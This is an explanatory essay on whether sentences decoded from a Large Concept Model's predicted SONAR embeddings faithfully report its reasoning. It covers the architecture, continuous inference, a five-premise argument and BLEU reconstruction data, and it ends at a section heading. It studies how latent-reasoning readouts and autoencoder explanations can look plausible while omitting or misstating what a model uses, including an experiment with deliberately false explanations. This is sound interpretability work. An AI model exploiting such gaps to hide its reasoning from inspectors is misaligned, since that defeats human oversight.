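# Do decoded sentence embeddings reliably report what a Large Concept Model is reasoning?

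## How a Large Concept Model predicts and decodes sentences

A Large Concept Model (LCM) is a language model that generates text one sentence at a time. Most language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They take in the tokens so far and output a probability for every token that might come next. An LCM instead works with sentence embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent whole sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The LCM takes in the embeddings of the sentences so far and outputs an embedding for the next one. A separate network, the decoder, turns that embedding into words.

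Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, introduced the design in *Large Concept Models* (December 2024). They motivate it with the example of a researcher who gives the same talk several times. The words differ each time, and the language may too, but the flow of ideas stays the same. They call such an idea a "concept" and, in their experiments, treat each sentence as one concept. Processing sentences instead of tokens also makes the model's sequences at least ten times shorter, since a typical sentence has ten to twenty tokens.

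The design makes the model's reasoning hard to follow, because a sentence embedding is a list of numbers that people cannot read. An observer has to depend on the words that the decoder produces from it. How well those words reflect what the model is working with depends partly on how the model's parts fit together.

### A short document, step by step

A document might contain two sentences: "The river rose a metre overnight. Engineers found cracks in the old bridge." Software first splits the text into sentences. Barrault and colleagues used a splitter named Segment Any Text and capped each piece at 200 characters, so the LCM sometimes handles part of a sentence as if it were a whole one. An existing encoder, SONAR, then converts the two sentences into vectors x₁ and x₂, each with 1,024 numbers.

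The LCM receives the vectors x₁ and x₂ in order, without the words they encode, and outputs a third vector, x̂₃, where the hat marks a prediction. Suppose x̂₃ lies close to the encoding of "The council closed the bridge to traffic." SONAR's decoder would then produce that sentence or a near paraphrase if set to English, or a French version if set to French. To continue the document, the LCM takes x₁, x₂ and x̂₃ and outputs x̂₄.

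The vectors x₁ and x₂ are genuine embeddings because each encodes a sentence. The vector x̂₃ is a predicted embedding, and there may be no sentence that encodes to exactly those 1,024 numbers.

### SONAR, the embedding space

SONAR predates the LCM and had a different purpose. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built it to translate between 200 languages and to find matching sentences across them. They started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model. Its encoder and decoder each have 24 transformer layers. The transformer is the standard network design for language, and it uses attention, a mechanism that lets every position in a text draw information from other positions.

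In an ordinary translation model, the encoder produces one vector per token, and the decoder attends to all of them as it generates text. Duquenne and colleagues instead average the encoder's token vectors into a single vector (mean pooling), and the decoder attends only to that vector at every step. Every sentence is therefore represented by 1,024 numbers, regardless of its length. The team also tried taking the maximum value in each position, which gave worse results, and using the encoder's output at the end-of-sentence marker, which made training unstable.

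Training combined three objectives. The translation objective rewards the decoder for writing the correct translation of a sentence from its vector alone. The denoising objective gives the encoder a corrupted sentence and rewards the decoder for restoring the clean one. The distance loss measures the squared difference between the vector of a sentence and the vector of its translation, and training pushes the two together. In the final recipe the weights are very unequal:

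total loss = translation loss + 0.1 × distance loss + 0.01 × denoising loss

The team gave denoising a low weight because training the decoder to reproduce sentences conflicted with aligning languages. In one trial, they added plain copying, where the decoder reproduces the input sentence, at full weight. The model learned to copy almost perfectly, but vectors for the same meaning in different languages moved apart, and the error rate on a hard test of matching sentences across languages rose from 19.6% to 65.7%. The final recipe lowered the error rate to 15.2%. SONAR thus gives up some exactness about wording to keep translations close together, which suits machine translation better than it suits someone who needs to know a vector's exact content.

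The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further on random points along the line between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector. The decoder was therefore trained on some vectors that the encoder did not produce, but all of these lie between the encodings of two sentences with the same meaning.

Barrault and colleagues used the existing SONAR encoder and decoder and kept both frozen throughout LCM training, which adjusts only the network between them. Training compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of the real next sentence. The decoder takes no part in this, so training does not reward a prediction for decoding into good or accurate text. The team fine-tuned separate versions of the decoder, one to handle added noise and one for the quantized vectors described below, but they did so outside the training of the LCM itself.

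### The LCM variants and what each outputs

Barrault and colleagues compared several designs, each with about 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All of them take the vectors of the preceding sentences as input and output a vector in SONAR space, but they differ in how they compute it.

The simplest version is the Base-LCM, a 32-layer transformer with a small layer at either end that rescales the vectors. Training minimises the squared distance ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖² between the predicted vector and the vector of the sentence that actually came next. The Base-LCM predicts only one vector for a given context, but many different sentences could follow the text about the cracks in the bridge. A model trained this way tends to predict the average of their vectors, which may not correspond to any sentence.

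The One-Tower and Two-Tower models use diffusion, the technique behind image generators such as DALL-E 3. Training starts from the genuine vector of the next sentence and mixes random noise into it:

noisy vector = α × clean vector + σ × noise, with α² + σ² = 1

The vector is almost intact when α is near 1 and is only noise when α is 0. The network receives the noisy vector, the noise level and the preceding sentences, and estimates the clean vector. Training penalises the squared error of that estimate. With training on many examples at many noise levels, the network becomes good at removing noise in a way that fits the context.

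Generation reverses this process. It starts with a vector of random numbers. The network estimates the clean vector, the procedure moves part of the way towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats at a lower noise level. Barrault and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and generated in 40 steps by default. The starting noise differs between runs, so the result can differ too. One run might end near the council closing the bridge, and another near the engineers ordering repairs. In this way, a diffusion model can settle on one continuation where the Base-LCM blends several. Each intermediate estimate is also a vector in SONAR space, so a decoder could in principle turn it into words.

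A step called guidance also adjusts the output. During training, the team hid the context from the network about 15% of the time so that it also learned to produce sentences without it. During generation, the model computes one estimate with the context and one without, then amplifies the difference, by a factor of 3 by default. Stronger guidance tied the output more closely to the preceding text, but it also increased paraphrasing of that text and moved the output further from the real next sentence. The resulting vector therefore depends partly on a setting the operator chooses.

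In the One-Tower model, a single transformer processes both the context and the noisy vector. The Two-Tower model splits this work between a 5-layer "contextualizer", which processes the preceding sentences, and a 13-layer "denoiser", which uses the contextualizer's output at each denoising step.

Finally, the quantized models build the vector by adding up 64 entries, one from each of 64 codebooks. Each codebook is a fixed list of 8,192 reference vectors. The first entry gives a rough approximation, and each later entry corrects part of the remaining error. One version of the model outputs a probability for each entry in the codebook, much as a token model does for words. Another outputs a target vector and picks a nearby entry. In both versions the result belongs to a finite set, but the set is enormous and most of its members need not match any sentence.

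After further training on story-writing, the Base-LCM scored 0.482 on an automatic measure of coherence from 0 to 1, the two quantized versions 0.704 and 0.847, Two-Tower 0.938 and One-Tower 0.968. A token-based model of similar size with the same training data scored 0.984. Barrault and colleagues then scaled up the Two-Tower design, which needs less memory than One-Tower, to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 142.4 billion sentences. On a standard news-summarization test, its summaries overlapped slightly more with the human-written ones than did those of Llama-3.1-8B, a token model from Meta (36.5 against 35.0), but a classifier rated them well below Llama's for fluency (0.77 against 0.97). The team acknowledges that LCMs are still far from matching leading models. "The LCM" below means the Two-Tower diffusion model unless another variant is named.

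### The generation loop

To write more than one sentence, the LCM predicts one vector at a time, adding each to the context for the next. It stops under either of two rules, which compare vectors and don't require any text. Every training document ends with the literal sentence "End of text.", so the LCM stops when a new vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the encoding of that sentence, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. It also stops when a new vector is nearly the same as the one before it, which is a sign of repetition.

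*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025), which studies a different sentence-level model, names two ways to feed a model's prediction back into it. In continuous inference, the predicted vector goes straight back into the model. In discretized inference, the decoder first turns the vector into a sentence, and the encoder converts that sentence into a new vector, which goes back into the model. The reliability of decoded text depends almost entirely on which method a system uses, because later steps depend on the words a person can read only in discretized inference.

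The LCM uses continuous inference, as Barrault and colleagues imply when they discuss an earlier model, SentenceVAE. They point out that SentenceVAE's input and output spaces do not match, so it must decode each predicted sentence and encode it again before continuing. An LCM does not need this step because its inputs and outputs are both SONAR vectors.

Working code confirms that an LCM feeds its predicted vectors back into itself without first turning them into text. mimir-lcm's *Model Card for Mimir-1.6B* includes a script that runs an independently trained LCM on the code Meta released. The script passes Meta's generator the model, a list of numerical settings and the vector for "End of text", but no text decoder. Without a decoder, the generator has no text to encode again, so what it feeds back must be the vectors. The script uses SONAR to turn the vectors into text only after the generator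 has returned the finished sequence. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026), two of whose authors helped to build the original LCM, likewise describes the LCM's generation as taking place entirely in the embedding space.

Continuous inference also gradually fills the model's context with its own predictions, whereas in training the context consists of embeddings of real sentences. When the model predicts the twentieth sentence of a story that began from a one-sentence prompt, 18 of the 19 vectors in the context are predictions. The team supplied the real preceding sentences at every step of its main comparison of next-sentence quality, so that comparison does not capture the effect of this difference.

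By contrast, when a token model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought), each token it writes becomes part of its next input. The model also keeps internal calculations about earlier tokens, but the same model run on the same tokens would reproduce them. If a line of the written reasoning is changed, the model continues from the changed line. The later steps are therefore computed from the written text, although that text can still give a misleading account of why the model reached its answer.

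An LCM predicts each new sentence vector from the earlier vectors, not from the decoded text. If someone replaced the decoded sentence "The council closed the bridge to traffic" with "The council kept the bridge open", the LCM would still continue from x̂₃. To have any effect, the editor would need to encode the new sentence and put its vector in place of x̂₃. Switching off the decoder would leave the sequence of vectors unchanged. Barrault and colleagues count this separation as a strength, since a single run of the model can yield text in many languages. It also means that the text an inspector reads is a translation of vectors the model has already predicted.

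Continuous inference also needs less compute than written chain-of-thought. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* estimates that attention compute is proportional to R² for continuous inference and L²R² for written chain-of-thought, where R is the number of reasoning steps and L is the number of tokens per step. With ten steps of twenty tokens each, that is 100 units against 40,000. Discretized inference keeps part of this saving only if the encoder and decoder need little compute or the text is long.

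The team also trained a One-Tower model to predict a "plan" vector at each paragraph break. The plan represents the topic of what should come next, and the sentences that follow are conditioned on it. An automatic judge rated the results slightly more coherent, at 2.82 out of 5 compared with 2.74. The team left the plans out of the text it gave the judge, so even with a perfect decoder, someone reading that text would not have seen the plans that helped shape it.

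### What followed the 2024 model

Some groups outside Meta have kept using SONAR. In *Mimir*, Musacchio, Siciliani and Basile (2026) of the University of Bari trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model that the script above runs. They used data in 46 languages, whereas Meta had used only English. *SONAR-LLM* also predicts SONAR vectors, but without diffusion. The frozen decoder turns each predicted vector into token probabilities, and training backpropagates the error in those probabilities through the decoder to update the model. Unlike the LCM, SONAR-LLM is therefore trained to predict vectors that decode into the right words.

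Other groups also train models to predict "concepts", but without using SONAR or treating each sentence as a unit. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) compresses a model's internal token states into larger units, learns a codebook for them and trains the model to predict the next unit. Its decoder also receives the token-level states, so the text, unlike an LCM's, does not come from the concept alone. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) justifies codebooks on the grounds that plain regression would let the model produce arbitrary vectors, a concern that applies directly to the LCM. Its system builds each prediction as a weighted mixture of codebook entries.

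Qiu and colleagues at Meta extended this work to images and video. They trained a vision encoder to place a video near the SONAR vector of its caption, and found that the LCM, which had learned from English text alone, could caption and summarize videos from those vectors. V-LCM, a version trained further on visual tasks, outperformed comparable vision-language models in 61 of the 62 languages tested. It keeps the Two-Tower design and the original SONAR space, so questions about what the 2024 decoder's output shows also apply to it.

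In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) present a successor to SONAR, trained on more than 4,200 language varieties as well as speech, computer code and mathematical expressions. They list "Large Concept Model" among the paper's keywords and train a language model, Spectrum, that takes the new embeddings as input. Its design is partly based on the Two-Tower layout, but it learns by predicting tokens, so its output side is closer to that of an ordinary language model.

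It is harder to establish whether Meta is still developing LCMs themselves. Embedding research that descends from the LCM was active there until at least June 19, 2026, the date of *Omnilingual SONAR*, but there is no public confirmation that it continued into the last months of the year. The released LCM code appears less active, since a copy of its documentation on Gitpedia's *Large concept model* page, updated in May 2026, still lists the quantized variant as "coming soon". Meta's most prominent model of the year, described in Meta AI's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), belongs to another family. It is a reasoning model with tool use and a visual chain of thought, built by a different part of the company, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, whose proposal for models that predict in embedding space Barrault and colleagues cite as related to their own, has left Meta to pursue it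 at a startup, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Meta's new head of AI research, Dawn Song, has named "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier, according to Hale (2026) in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. The 7-billion-parameter model of 2024 remains the largest text LCM for which Meta is known to have released results.

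## What it means for decoded text to report the model's content

The sentences that SONAR's decoder produces for an LCM serve both as the system's final output and as evidence about the model's reasoning. Suppose one of them is "The council closed the bridge to traffic." As final output, the sentence is what the system produced, so it can be wrong only about the bridge. As evidence about the model's reasoning, it can misreport the vector it was decoded from. Whether it reports that vector accurately doesn't depend on whether the council closed the bridge.

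Barrault and colleagues encourage the second use when they describe the LCM as modelling "the underlying reasoning process" rather than its expression in a particular language. To judge whether decoded text is good evidence of that process, we need to define a good report.

### Four properties of a decoded sentence

A decoded sentence is a faithful readout if it states what the model's later steps use from its vector. Being fluent, matching a sentence that someone encoded, or stating what the vector holds is not enough.

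Fluency is the easiest property of decoded text to see and the least informative, because SONAR's decoder began as a translation model and tends to write well-formed sentences. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlighting would not show how the model decides. Similarly, garbled sentences from an LCM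 might warn a reader that something has gone wrong without showing what the model was reasoning about.

Reconstruction fidelity is how closely decoded text matches the sentence that was encoded, so it can't be measured for a predicted embedding, which has no original to match. Duquenne and colleagues show SONAR reproducing a long sentence about a diabetes researcher with the names intact, but with "chair" changed to "chairman" and "cautioned" to "warned". Good reconstruction may reveal little about how well generated vectors decode. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes FLaRe, which, like an LCM, generates vectors by denoising and can turn them into text with a frozen decoder. Its vectors stand for whole chains of arithmetic reasoning instead of single sentences. The paper compares 66 encoder-decoder pairs on how exactly they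 reproduced written reasoning and on how often the text decoded from newly generated vectors reached the right answer. The correlation was −0.12, so the pairs that reconstructed text better did not tend to reach the right answer more often.

A vector can hold information that later steps don't use. Suppose a vector holds that the council closed the bridge at night, and the decoder writes only "The council closed the bridge to traffic." If the following sentences depend only on the closure, the text is a faithful readout even though it omits the time. If the next sentence is "Most drivers slept through the announcement", the text has left out the time even though the model used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes, for neural networks in general, between all the information someone could decode from an internal state and the information later computation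 uses. It recommends changing the information to see whether the later computation changes as expected.

A faithful readout is decoded text that states whatever content in the vector the model's later steps use. Decoded text is unfaithful if it omits content that those steps use or adds content that they do not. The definition does not require the reasoning to be correct. If the model wrongly infers that the bridge collapsed and continues from there, "The bridge collapsed" is a faithful readout. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a study of models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, instead calls a thinking process faithful if it is both procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer. Causal coupling matters here too, but requiring correctness would exclude the mistakes that an inspector most wants to find. Jacovi and Goldberg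 likewise advise against testing faithfulness with human-supplied right answers, because people also need to interpret a model's wrong predictions.

The looped-model study also argues that text decoded from its latent states faithfully reflects what the model represents at that point, because the model is trained directly to predict words from those states. That argument does not apply to the LCM, because its training leaves out the decoder.

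Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any interpretation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always fail in some cases. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, decoded text might report the model's content well for simple statements of events but poorly for sentences full of numbers.

### Notation and the remainder

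Four symbols make these distinctions easier to state:

- v is a predicted vector, such as the x̂₃ of the bridge example.
- D(v) is the text that the decoder writes from v.
- E(D(v)) is the round trip, the vector that the encoder returns for that text.
- r = v − E(D(v)) is the remainder, the part of v that the text leaves out.

The length of the remainder, ‖r‖, is the round-trip displacement. Rearranging the last line gives v = E(D(v)) + r. Discretized inference passes only E(D(v)) to the next step, while continuous inference, which the LCM uses, passes the remainder too.

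Barrault and colleagues report a round-trip measure, the distance from E(D(v)) to the embedding of the real next sentence. This does not give ‖r‖, which is the distance from E(D(v)) to v. On a set of short stories, the Two-Tower model's predictions were on average 0.233 from the real next sentence, and their round trips were on average 0.231 from it. By the triangle inequality, the average ‖r‖ could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.464, since v and E(D(v)) could be close together or on opposite sides of the real sentence.

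A small remainder does not guarantee that a text is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The reward was higher when the rebuilt state was closer to the original. They note that nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the state.

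*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two such systems trained on the same language model. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was attending to, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. At the end of training, 99.3% of the second system's statements were still implausible, meaning that they did not fit the text the model had read. Only 7.6% of the first system's statements were plausible. Yet the second system recovered 68% of the variation in the model's internal states, against 70% for the first, possibly because a few correct details, such as the last word of the passage, were enough to rebuild most of the state.

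Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify a state without correctly describing what it does. They give the example of an explanation with two parts: the state responds to words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the state, the second could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

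SONAR is less exposed to this problem because its encoder and decoder stayed frozen while the LCM trained, so they could not develop a private code for the LCM's vectors. A small remainder is therefore fair evidence that D(v) is close to the content of v, but it is not evidence of how the LCM uses v. An inspector who reads the decoded sentence as a step in the reasoning is adding an assumption about that use.

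We can only show that a model uses the content of decoded text by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the model's state from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The equivalent test for an LCM is to feed it E(D(v)) in place of v and compare what it generates next.

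### The argument for trusting the text

The case for treating D(v) as a faithful readout rests on five premises:

1. SONAR preserves a sentence's content.
2. Predicted vectors lie close enough to genuine ones for the decoder to read them correctly.
3. The words come from the vector, not from the decoder.
4. Later steps use nothing in the vector that the text omits.
5. The reasoning passes through these vectors.

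Premises 1 to 3 connect the text to the vector, and premises 4 and 5 connect the vector to the reasoning. If any of them is false, the text may still happen to be right, but an inspector cannot rely on it.

Suppose premise 1 is false and the encoder gives "The river rose a metre" and "The river rose two metres" almost the same vector. The LCM then cannot distinguish the two sentences, and a reader who sees "a metre" in the decoded text will wrongly conclude that the model represents that figure. Information can also be lost in decoding, if the vector distinguishes the two figures but the decoder writes the wrong one. The model then continues from the correct figure, which the reader never sees.

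If premise 2 is false, the decoder receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, and it may still produce an ordinary sentence. Barrault and colleagues describe the possible sentences as "a cloud of points" in SONAR space, and expect the decoder to shift a stray prediction towards the nearest plausible region. Ouali and colleagues measured a similar effect in FLaRe by comparing two ways of getting answers to school mathematics problems from the generated vectors. Either the model answered directly from the vectors, or the frozen decoder wrote out the reasoning and the team took the answer from that text. After the first stage of training, the decoded answers were right 61.3% of the time and the direct answers 55.3%. The team attributes the gap to the decoder hiding flaws in the vectors. Decoded text can therefore look better than the vectors the model uses.

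If premise 3 is false, part of the sentence comes from the decoder's prior. After "closed the bridge", the words "to traffic" are a safe guess. Duquenne and colleagues caution that the decoder's language modelling can restore information that the embedding lacks. Such a guess may be correct, but it fails a test that Šekrst and Geld take from the philosopher Robert Nozick: a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A decoder relying on its prior would write "to traffic" even if the vector meant that the council had closed the bridge to pedestrians. A better decoder may make this problem worse. In FLaRe, a larger, fine-tuned decoder gave the best results, and Ouali and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the encoder can omit details the decoder can recover.

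If premise 4 is false, the text is accurate but incomplete, and the remainder carries the missing content forward. For example, a vector might encode both the closure of the bridge and a sense of alarm that the decoder does not express. Later sentences would then become more alarmist for no reason visible in the text. The length of the remainder cannot settle whether this is happening. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models that reason in internal vectors, a vector's influence on the answer is often concentrated in a few directions. A short remainder could therefore matter more than a long one, depending on where it points.

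If premise 5 is false, the sentences can form an orderly sequence but play little part in reaching the conclusion. The model might compute its conclusion inside its layers, directly from the prompt, and produce the intermediate sentences only because documents in its training data contained similar ones. Each decoded sentence could then match its vector perfectly without showing the inspector how the model reached its conclusion.

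### Three hard cases

**Two vectors with one decoding.** Let v and v′ be different vectors that both decode to the sentence s. Such pairs must exist, because the vectors vary continuously while sentences of limited length are finite in number. Duquenne and colleagues note that deep decoders, like SONAR's, map different points to the same sentence more easily than shallow ones. Both vectors have the same round trip, E(s), so the whole difference between them lies in their remainders:

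r − r′ = (v − E(s)) − (v′ − E(s)) = v − v′

If the difference between v and v′ affects only the choice of words, s can be a faithful readout of both. But if the model continues from v with text about traffic delays and from v′ with text about the mayor's resignation, s omits something the model used in at least one case, and premise 4 fails.

Designers may even want many vectors to decode to the same text. Ouali and colleagues corrupted FLaRe's training data so that vectors near a given chain of reasoning would all decode to it. This reduced exact reconstruction from 99.8% to 96.8% but raised the accuracy of the direct answers from 43.8% to 47.1%. Making a decoder more tolerant of imperfect predictions also makes it harder to tell from the text how those predictions differ.

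**A vector midway between two sentences.** Let a be "The council closed the bridge to traffic" and b be "The engineers ordered repairs", and let the model predict the midpoint m = ½E(a) + ½E(b). The decoder might write a, b or some blend of them. If it writes a, the remainder is

r = m − E(a) = ½(E(b) − E(a))

which points from the first sentence straight towards the second. The text gives no sign of b, but the remainder does.

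It is less clear what the midpoint itself means. It could represent both events, uncertainty between them or nothing coherent. SONAR's training does not settle this, because the decoder was trained only on points between sentences with the same meaning. We can still judge whether a readout is faithful, because the definition depends on how the model uses the midpoint. If the model goes on to describe scaffolding and repair crews, then *a* alone was not a faithful readout.

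A model that produces such a vector may not be weighing two options. Earlier researchers studied Coconut, a model that feeds its internal vectors back to itself in place of written reasoning. They found signs that its vectors held several paths through a puzzle at once and then narrowed to the right one, and they concluded that the model was weighing those paths. Aswal and colleagues found the same narrowing in a control model without the feedback, so the pattern alone does not show that the feedback produces a search.

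**A sentence can be decoded correctly but ignored by later steps.** D(v) states exactly what v holds, but the model would continue in the same way without v. Premise 4 holds trivially, because later steps use nothing from the vector and therefore nothing that the text omits, but Premise 5 fails. The text records the vector accurately but is not a faithful readout, because it appears as a step in the reasoning even though the vector made no difference to what followed.

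The same model design can depend on its internal reasoning vectors for one task and not for another. When Aswal and colleagues removed these vectors from Coconut, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a graph puzzle, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) also found that Coconut and a similar model, CODI, rarely needed any of their reasoning vectors on two logic tasks. On arithmetic, where the models did need them, the expected reasoning steps were decodable in 65–93% of correctly answered problems. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found late-layer states that revealed the count but no longer affected the answer, and middle-layer states that could change the answer but revealed little about the count.

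How much a model uses its vectors is a matter of degree. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the vectors had almost no effect on answers to the graph puzzle, but greatly amplifying particular directions in them could still change the answers. They suggest that the model may have other routes to the answer when the vectors are missing. Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a problem and replaced the original problem's vectors with those that FLaRe generated for the new version. The answer followed the inserted vectors in 40% of cases after the first training stage and 37% after the second, compared with 97% for a model given written reasoning. On pairs of problems that FLaRe had solved correctly beforehand, the figures rose to 91% and 76%.

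For an LCM, the result also depends on how many later sentences one checks. The model can still use every earlier sentence vector in its context window, so the vector for the bridge closure might have no effect on the next ten sentences and then determine the eleventh, in which an ambulance has to find another route.

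## What is lost when a sentence is encoded and decoded

The first premise of the argument for trusting decoded text is that SONAR preserves a sentence's content. A simple test, called auto-encoding, is to encode a sentence, decode its vector into the same language and compare the two texts. The test doesn't involve the LCM, so the decoder receives the embedding of a real sentence, the easiest kind of vector for it to decode. If SONAR loses a detail even then, text decoded from an LCM's predictions is unlikely to report that detail reliably.

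A single auto-encoding score reflects both the details that the encoder leaves out of the vector and the details that the decoder fails to write. Running different decoders on the same vectors helps separate the two, because any difference in scores must come from the decoders.

### How BLEU scores a reconstruction

Researchers usually score auto-encoding with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Let p₁ be the fraction of single words in the decoded text that also occur in the original, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same fractions for runs of two, three and four words. Then

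BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B drops below 1 if the decoded text is shorter than the original. A perfect copy scores 100. To score a whole collection, researchers add up the counts from all its sentences before taking the fractions.

Take the ten-word sentence "The council closed the old bridge to traffic on Monday" and three possible decodings of it:

| Decoded sentence | Same meaning? | BLEU |
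|---|---|---|
| The council shut the old bridge to traffic on Monday | Yes | 71 |
| The council opened the old bridge to traffic on Monday | No | 71 |
| The council shut the old bridge to vehicles on Monday | Nearly | 35 |

In the first two rows one word differs, so the fractions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 0.25, and the fourth root of that is 0.71. The formula gives the same score to a synonym and to a word that reverses the meaning. In the third row, two harmless substitutions break up most of the longer runs, so a good paraphrase scores half as much as a contradiction.

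Duquenne and colleagues illustrate SONAR with a real reconstruction of the sentence about the diabetes researcher, which shows the same thing. Three of the sentence's 36 words change: "chair" becomes "chairman", "cautioned" becomes "warned", and "early days" becomes "early stages". All the names are unchanged. Counting whole words, the reconstruction scores about 82. An inspector would lose almost nothing by reading it instead of the original, although "chairman" suggests a man and "chair" does not. The score would have been the same if the decoder had kept "chair" but replaced Halifax, where the university is, with another city.

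A BLEU score in the 80s could therefore mean that SONAR replaces a few words with synonyms, or that it gets one important word wrong in many sentences. There is some evidence that synonyms account for much of the shortfall. Duquenne and colleagues also trained encoders that place spoken sentences in SONAR space, and used the text decoder to transcribe English recordings. The transcripts scored 69.7 on BLEU, compared with 81.3 for Whisper, a dedicated speech recognizer. On BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors in a language model and so counts synonyms as close matches, SONAR scored 0.951 and Whisper 0.972. The team attributes the BLEU gap to SONAR's paraphrasing. But BERTScore can also stay high when a wrong word is of the right type, such as one city in place of another, so this comparison supports their explanation without ruling out errors of fact.

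### The cost of aligning languages

Duquenne and colleagues tried several combinations of training objectives before choosing SONAR's. The table gives their results, averaged over 200 languages. The first two columns of figures use spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into pieces of words so it works for languages written without spaces. The last column is the error rate on the hard matching test, in which a sentence's vector must be closer to the vector of its English translation than to that of any decoy. The decoys include copies of the translations with a name, a number or the logic changed.

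| Training objectives | Auto-encoding | Translation into English | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and distance loss | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| SONAR (all but plain copying) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with the further-trained decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

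The copying model's score of 94.6 shows that 1,024 numbers can hold nearly every word of an ordinary sentence. Duquenne and colleagues conclude that the vector's fixed size is not a hard limit. SONAR loses information because of its training objective.

SONAR's training rewards vectors that are the same across languages. French might use one verb where English can choose between "cautioned" and "warned", so the French sentence can share a vector with both English ones only if the vector omits the difference. The same pressure applies to word order, register and other matters of style. Training therefore encourages SONAR to lose the kind of detail that changed in the diabetes sentence. It doesn't encourage SONAR to lose facts, since a correct translation keeps names, figures and negation.

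A comparison with NLLB 1B, the translation model from which SONAR was built, suggests that the low score of 32.4 overstates what the vectors lose. NLLB's decoder has access to every token of the input, yet the model scored only 39.0 when asked to reproduce sentences. It had not been trained for that task, and translation models tend to reword. A model can therefore get a low auto-encoding score even when no information is missing.

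Between the last two rows of the table, further training of the decoder raised the auto-encoding score by 9.3 points while the encoder stayed frozen. The vectors were identical, so those 9.3 points cannot reflect anything the encoder had left out. An inspector with the first decoder would have read a less exact report of the same vectors. The gain does not prove that the vectors held every recovered word, because a better decoder may also guess better. But it means that a score from any one decoder sets only a rough upper limit on what the encoder loses.

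### Reconstruction in English

An average over 200 languages says little about the text an inspector of an LCM would usually read, since Meta trained its LCMs on English. Barrault and colleagues tested English separately, on the development portion of Flores, a collection of sentences with translations into many languages, and on random samples of 10,000 sentences from three other sources. They compared the existing decoder with one that they had trained further:

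| English text | Existing decoder | Noise-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flores | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 web pages | 75.7 | 87.5 |

These scores are far above 41.7 mainly because the lower figure averages English with many languages for which translation models have little training data. The two teams also used different portions of Flores and different versions of BLEU, so the gap of nearly 38 points between 41.7 and 79.5 does not measure English's advantage exactly. The English figures are the better guide to premise 1 when someone decodes an LCM's vectors into English. The multilingual average suggests that decoding the same vectors into a language with little training data may produce much less faithful text.

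Barrault and colleagues built the second decoder to handle imperfect vectors from an LCM. They encoded a sample of English text from their training data, added random noise to the vectors, and trained the decoder to reproduce the original sentences. This improved its results even on vectors without added noise, closing about half of the gap to a perfect score on three of the four sources.

The noise may not explain the whole improvement. The new decoder also specialized in English and was trained on the kind of text used to train language models, whereas SONAR's original training used translated sentences. The gain was smallest on Flores (8.5 points), which resembles that translation data, and largest on books (15.1 points), as one would expect if familiarity with the material explains part of the improvement. Either way, the encoder again stayed the same, so much of what the existing decoder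 gets wrong in English is information that the vector holds but the decoder fails to recover. This loss is more troublesome for an inspector than loss in encoding, because the LCM receives the vector, not the decoded text.

Long sentences with several clauses are also harder for the decoder than the short examples about the bridge. To choose a method for splitting documents, Barrault and colleagues auto-encoded about 500,000 sentences from 10,000 documents and grouped the reconstruction scores by sentence length. Without a cap on length, scores fell most for sentences above 250 characters. The team therefore cut longer sentences into pieces of at most 200 characters, which raised the scores. They also suggest that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, although cutting it does not always separate those concepts cleanly.

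### Fragility: how much room for error a sentence has

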